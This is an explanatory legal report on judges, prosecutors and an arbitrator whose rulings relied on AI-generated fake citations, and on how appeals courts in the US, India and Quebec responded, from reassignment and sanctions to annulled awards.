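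Five judges and a computer scientist had already published more specific guidelines in the Sedona Conference Journal. They accepted AI for searching and summarizing the papers in a case, and for legal research if the tool was trained on a comprehensive collection of precedent and the user knows it can make mistakes. They also warned that no known generative AI tool had solved the hallucination problem as of February 2025. The intern's use of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, fits poorly with the advice on research. But the clerk's use of Perplexity, as Wingate described it, was close to the summarizing they accepted, and the draft still contained parties and witnesses from outside the case. Limiting AI to low-risk tasks would not have been enough unless someone also checked the draft against the court file.

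### The Fifth Circuit removes Wingate from the case

After the restraining order, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction against the Mississippi law, and the state appealed. At oral argument, one appeals judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

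On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and directed the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" and called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least." The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed with the result but joined only the opinion's final paragraph. She added that the new judge should make sure teachers remain free to teach students not to discriminate.

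Besides faulting the invented material, the majority found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and it spent ten pages telling the next judge how to interpret the law. The fabrications that Robinson describes were in the restraining order and its corrected version, whereas the state was appealing the later injunction. It is therefore unclear whether the plaintiffs would have lost their injunction over the fabrications alone. The fabrications probably mattered more to the reassignment, which the Fifth Circuit calls extraordinary and rarely orders. The court has two tests for reassignment, and the majority found that the case met both.

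Smith went further, writing that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had manipulated the law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda," as Arrington reports. The invented parties and witnesses are weak evidence of such a motive. They suggest that nobody checked the draft, and Wingate had little to gain from naming plaintiffs when the state could easily show they were not in the case.

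The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional. But the state can now enforce the blocked parts, including the ban on requiring diversity training, according to Bates (2026), in *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*. The reversal most immediately hurt the plaintiffs, who had not written the order. They can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal.

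### No sanction for either judge

The Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate, and Charlotin lists no monetary penalty for either judge. His database also lists several rulings against lawyers dated 23 July 2025, the day both judges withdrew their orders. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas lawyer admitted that his law clerk had used AI and that he had failed to verify the citations, which is much the same explanation that Neals and Wingate gave. The court fined him $2,500 and sent him for training.

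In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible for citing four fabricated cases, removed them from the lawsuit and referred them to the bar. Real cases might support the same arguments, but she called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanctions. By that standard, Neals would get no credit for reaching the same result with a corrected opinion.

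Not every lawyer fares so badly. Most of the US lawyer entries that Vaquill counted record no professional sanction. Losing a case in a published opinion full of insults is also a penalty for a judge, even if it costs no money.

Bruce Green, who teaches legal ethics at Fordham, told Bloomberg Law that judges can face sanctions for the same kinds of errors as lawyers, because ethics rules require them to work competently and diligently. ABA Journal reported his comments in July 2025, before either judge had admitted that AI was involved in the orders. Complaints about a federal judge's conduct go through a separate process from appeals, so the Fifth Circuit's decision not to punish Wingate does not settle whether he broke those rules.

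## Rulings and awards that relied on fake authorities in Georgia, India, Italy and Quebec

Neals and Wingate both traced the false material in their orders to their own staff. Fake authorities can also come from one of the parties, if the judge signs a lawyer's proposed order or repeats citations from a brief. Appeals courts do not always learn the source, but they still have to decide whether the ruling should stand. This is hardest when real law supports the result, and courts in India and Quebec have answered that question differently.

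### Orders written by the winning lawyer

A Georgia trial judge cited two cases that do not exist when refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce, as Shahid pointed out to the Court of Appeals of Georgia in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). Her husband had divorced her in Georgia in 2022, after she said she had moved to Texas. He had notified her only by publication, a public notice that stands in for delivering the papers. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

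The order appeared to come from the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch. She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, which is good circumstantial evidence that the judge signed her text. But the appeals court, which can't settle disputed facts, made no finding on "who (or what)" had put the cases into the order. It also had no proof of AI use and could "only speculate" that AI had written Lynch's brief on appeal.

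In that brief, Lynch did not respond to Shahid's complaint about the two cases. Seven of her 15 citations were to cases that do not exist, and four were to real cases that did not support her point. She relied on one of the invented cases to request attorney's fees. The court ordered her to pay Shahid $2,500, the highest penalty its rules allow.

The evidence is stronger in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. State* (2026), labeled "Prosecutor, Judge" in the database. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in September 2025, in an order largely written by the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie. The justices initially listed nine citations in the order that were either fake or did not support the point they were cited for.

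The justices seem to have found the problem themselves. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson confronted Leslie about the fake cases at oral argument in March 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in the version she gave the trial judge, and that someone had revised her draft. Nine days later, she acknowledged in a filing with a sworn affidavit that she had used AI to draft the state's briefs and the proposed order, and that nobody had checked the citations. She also identified 12 more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the Supreme Court.

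On 5 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of legal training. It also admonished her office. Two justices dissented from the admonishment because the district attorney had already apologized, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies. The court did not reprimand the trial judge who had signed the order, but it noted that its sanctions did not limit the state's judicial conduct commission.

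The court vacated the order and told the trial court to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers. Payne's conviction stands in the meantime. For other cases, the court only "strongly encourage[d]" trial judges to review proposed orders carefully.

In both Georgia cases, the lawyer had used the fake citations in a brief before they appeared in the order, so the judge and the other side had two chances to catch them. A judge who has already accepted a lawyer's argument may be less likely to check its citations when they reappear in a proposed order.

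Some Georgia trial judges have made rules to address AI-fabricated citations. Judge Craig Schwall of Fulton County issued a standing order on AI in briefs and proposed orders on 11 July 2025, less than two weeks after *Shahid*, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Judge Emadi issued Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026), which also covers proposed orders. Certification makes it easier to hold a lawyer responsible for a fake citation, but judges still have to look up the cases to avoid signing an order that contains one.

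Michael Wilner, the special master in *Lacey v. State Farm*, avoided relying on fake authorities in May 2025 by looking up the cases cited in a brief. He had found the brief persuasive and wanted to learn more, and he discovered that some of the cases did not exist.

In December 2024, an Indian tax tribunal relied on fake authorities in its decision in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*. The tribunal seems to have repeated them from one side's arguments rather than from a proposed order. It later withdrew the decision.

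### Fake precedents from a judge's own research

In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a property dispute in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, the fake cases apparently came from the judge. The trial court had appointed a lawyer as a commissioner to record the property's physical features, and the defendants objected to the report. In August 2025 the judge dismissed their objections, citing four precedents. The defendants told the state's High Court that none of the precedents existed.

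When the High Court asked for an explanation, the judge admitted that the citations were AI-generated but claimed to have used them in good faith, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. Charlotin labels the entry "Judge" and counts four fabricated cases.

Shrivastava (2026) gives the one conflicting account in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, writing that a litigant had cited the cases to the trial court. The judge's admission is better evidence, although Verdictum does not report who typed the prompt. In its interim order of 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), the Supreme Court of India also wrote of the trial court "deploying" the fake judgments.

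The source of the fake citations is less certain in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). The bank wanted to put Essel Infraprojects into insolvency proceedings because Essel had guaranteed another company's unpaid loans. Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, argued that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to a different company. A company-law tribunal in Mumbai sided with the bank in August 2024 and cited six precedents. An appeal tribunal upheld the decision in September 2025 and listed all six in its ruling without noticing anything wrong.

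Singh's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the precedents were fake and probably AI-generated. The justices checked all six and found that three do not exist. The other three are real decisions, one cited under the wrong name, but they do not contain the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them.

The bank swore that its lawyers had not cited the precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank had an interest in saying so, since its lawyers might otherwise have been to blame. The justices repeated the bank's account without deciding who had introduced the material. They treated AI as the source, and on 2 July 2026 they set aside both tribunals' decisions.

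Italy's entry is ruling no. 25455/2025 of the Court of Cassation, the country's highest court for ordinary appeals. The ruling seems to concern a lower court's judgment that cited nonexistent precedents, and AI use appears to be suspected, not established.

### An arbitrator's award in Quebec

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) is the most detailed judgment on a decision-maker's own use of AI. In *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* (2026), Ziegler and Cyr call it the first Canadian decision on the subject.

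Osman, a care provider, claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health institution in Montreal. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. Osman's association, ARIHQ, sent the notice nearly three years after the institution refused to pay. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, he dismissed the claim because the notice was late.

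Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award. Five of its authorities were fake:

- **An article.** Nobody could find the piece on time limits that Jeanniot attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand.
- **Three court decisions.** Their reference numbers led to unrelated cases.
- **An arbitral award.** SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that it does not exist. A real labor case has a similar reference number, but it concerned a time limit set by law, not by contract.

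The health institution argued that the court needed expert evidence to find that Jeanniot had used AI. Judge Martin Sheehan replied that the standard of proof in a civil case is the balance of probabilities. He noted that the five authorities were the only legal support for Jeanniot's own reasoning, and that the other case citations were in passages summarizing the parties' positions. This makes it less likely that Jeanniot had copied the fakes from one of the parties, though Sheehan cited no admission from Jeanniot.

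Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The fake authorities are stronger evidence of the failure to review than of the delegation, because Jeanniot could have decided the case himself and then used AI to find support for his decision, as Neals may have done in *CorMedix*. But Sheehan quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal, which said that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. If so, an arbitrator who leaves the reasons to AI skips part of the work of deciding, even if he chose the outcome himself.

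### Whether a fake citation voids a ruling

Shahid argued that the order against her was "void on its face" because of the two fake cases. The Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated the order on narrower grounds. The trial court's hearing had no transcript, so the appeals court would normally have presumed that the judge had followed the law, but the fake cases rebutted that presumption. The court therefore could not review the decision properly and ordered a new hearing.

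The Andhra Pradesh and Quebec courts dealt more directly with what happens if the result is legally sound.

| | Andhra Pradesh High Court, January 2026 | Quebec Superior Court, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision under challenge | A trial judge's order rejecting objections to a commissioner's report | An arbitrator's final dismissal of a claim |
| Real law behind the result | Settled principles on how courts use such reports | A Court of Appeal ruling that enforced a 120-day notice clause |
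| Effect of the fake citations | A failure to verify, which called for a warning | A serious breach of the arbitration procedure |
| Outcome | The order stood | The court annulled the award |

Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari of the Andhra Pradesh court held that fake citations do not invalidate an order "when the law stated in the order and its application is correct," Verdictum reported. The stakes were fairly low because the commissioner's report was only one piece of evidence and the defendants could still challenge it at trial, whereas the Quebec award had ended Osman's case.

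The two courts also had different powers. A Quebec court can't annul an award because the arbitrator got the law wrong, but it can if he didn't follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan held that this procedure includes the parties' right to a decision by the person they chose. An award can therefore be annulled for citing fake cases even if its result is defensible, although it could survive if the arbitrator had badly misread real ones. This follows from the parties' agreement, in which they accepted the risk that Jeanniot would make a legal mistake but not the risk that someone or something else would do his job.

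The Quebec Superior Court weighs the seriousness of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the process and the effect on the award. Sheehan accepted that an award might stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. He also suggested that on an ordinary appeal a court might uphold a legally correct decision despite the breach, though he did not have to rule on this. The High Court in Andhra Pradesh, like a court hearing such an appeal, could examine the law for itself, so the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest.

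Sheehan found that the breach had probably affected Jeanniot's decision, because better checking might have made him reconsider. This is plausible because the Court of Appeal's ruling supported the result but did not require it, and the parties had told Sheehan that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. The parties now have to choose a new arbitrator, who may dismiss the claim again.

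India's Supreme Court has since taken a much stricter position. In its February order in *Gummadi*, it declared that basing a decision on fake judgments was "a misconduct," not an error, and told the trial court not to rely on the commissioner's report for the time being. At a hearing on 5 May, it asked the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to form an expert committee. It issued no formal order that day and postponed the case until 26 May, according to Shrivastava.

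The same two justices, P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, then announced a general rule in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. The Supreme Court of India held that a ruling that relies on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law," and that courts must set it aside even if only "an iota" of such material enters the decision-making, whether or not it influenced the result. The justices did not mention *Gummadi*, but their rule is incompatible with Tilhari's reasoning, and Supreme Court rulings bind India's lower courts.

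The justices applied the rule even though the appeal tribunal had another argument for its decision, which did not depend on the fake precedents. It had also relied on a clause in Essel's guarantee under which the guarantee would survive a merger with another company. The justices set the decision aside, expressed no view on who should win, and asked the Mumbai tribunal to decide again, preferably within two weeks. The bank lost an almost two-year-old decision in its favour because of citations that, according to its affidavit, its lawyers had never used.

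The Indian rule spares courts from having to work out how much a fake case influenced a judge, which is often impossible. But it lets a losing party reopen a sound decision over a single bad citation, even one supplied by its own lawyer. It also gives judges a reason not to follow the example of the trial judge in *Gummadi*, who admitted the error. Sheehan's test avoids these problems and seems better for a long judgment with one stray fake. It was easy to apply in Quebec because every authority behind the arbitrator's reasoning was fake, but it will be harder to apply to a ruling that mixes real and fake cases.

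The Indian justices were less strict about judges who relied on fake precedents than about the rulings those judges wrote. In July they called it misconduct for a lawyer to cite AI-generated precedents without checking them, but only "a serious lapse" for a judge to rely on them. They directed the Bar Council to work out disciplinary action for lawyers but gave no such instruction for judges. They expected formal regulations to follow. The Supreme Court's AI committee had released a preliminary draft for the courts on 3 June 2026, according to Chambers and Partners.
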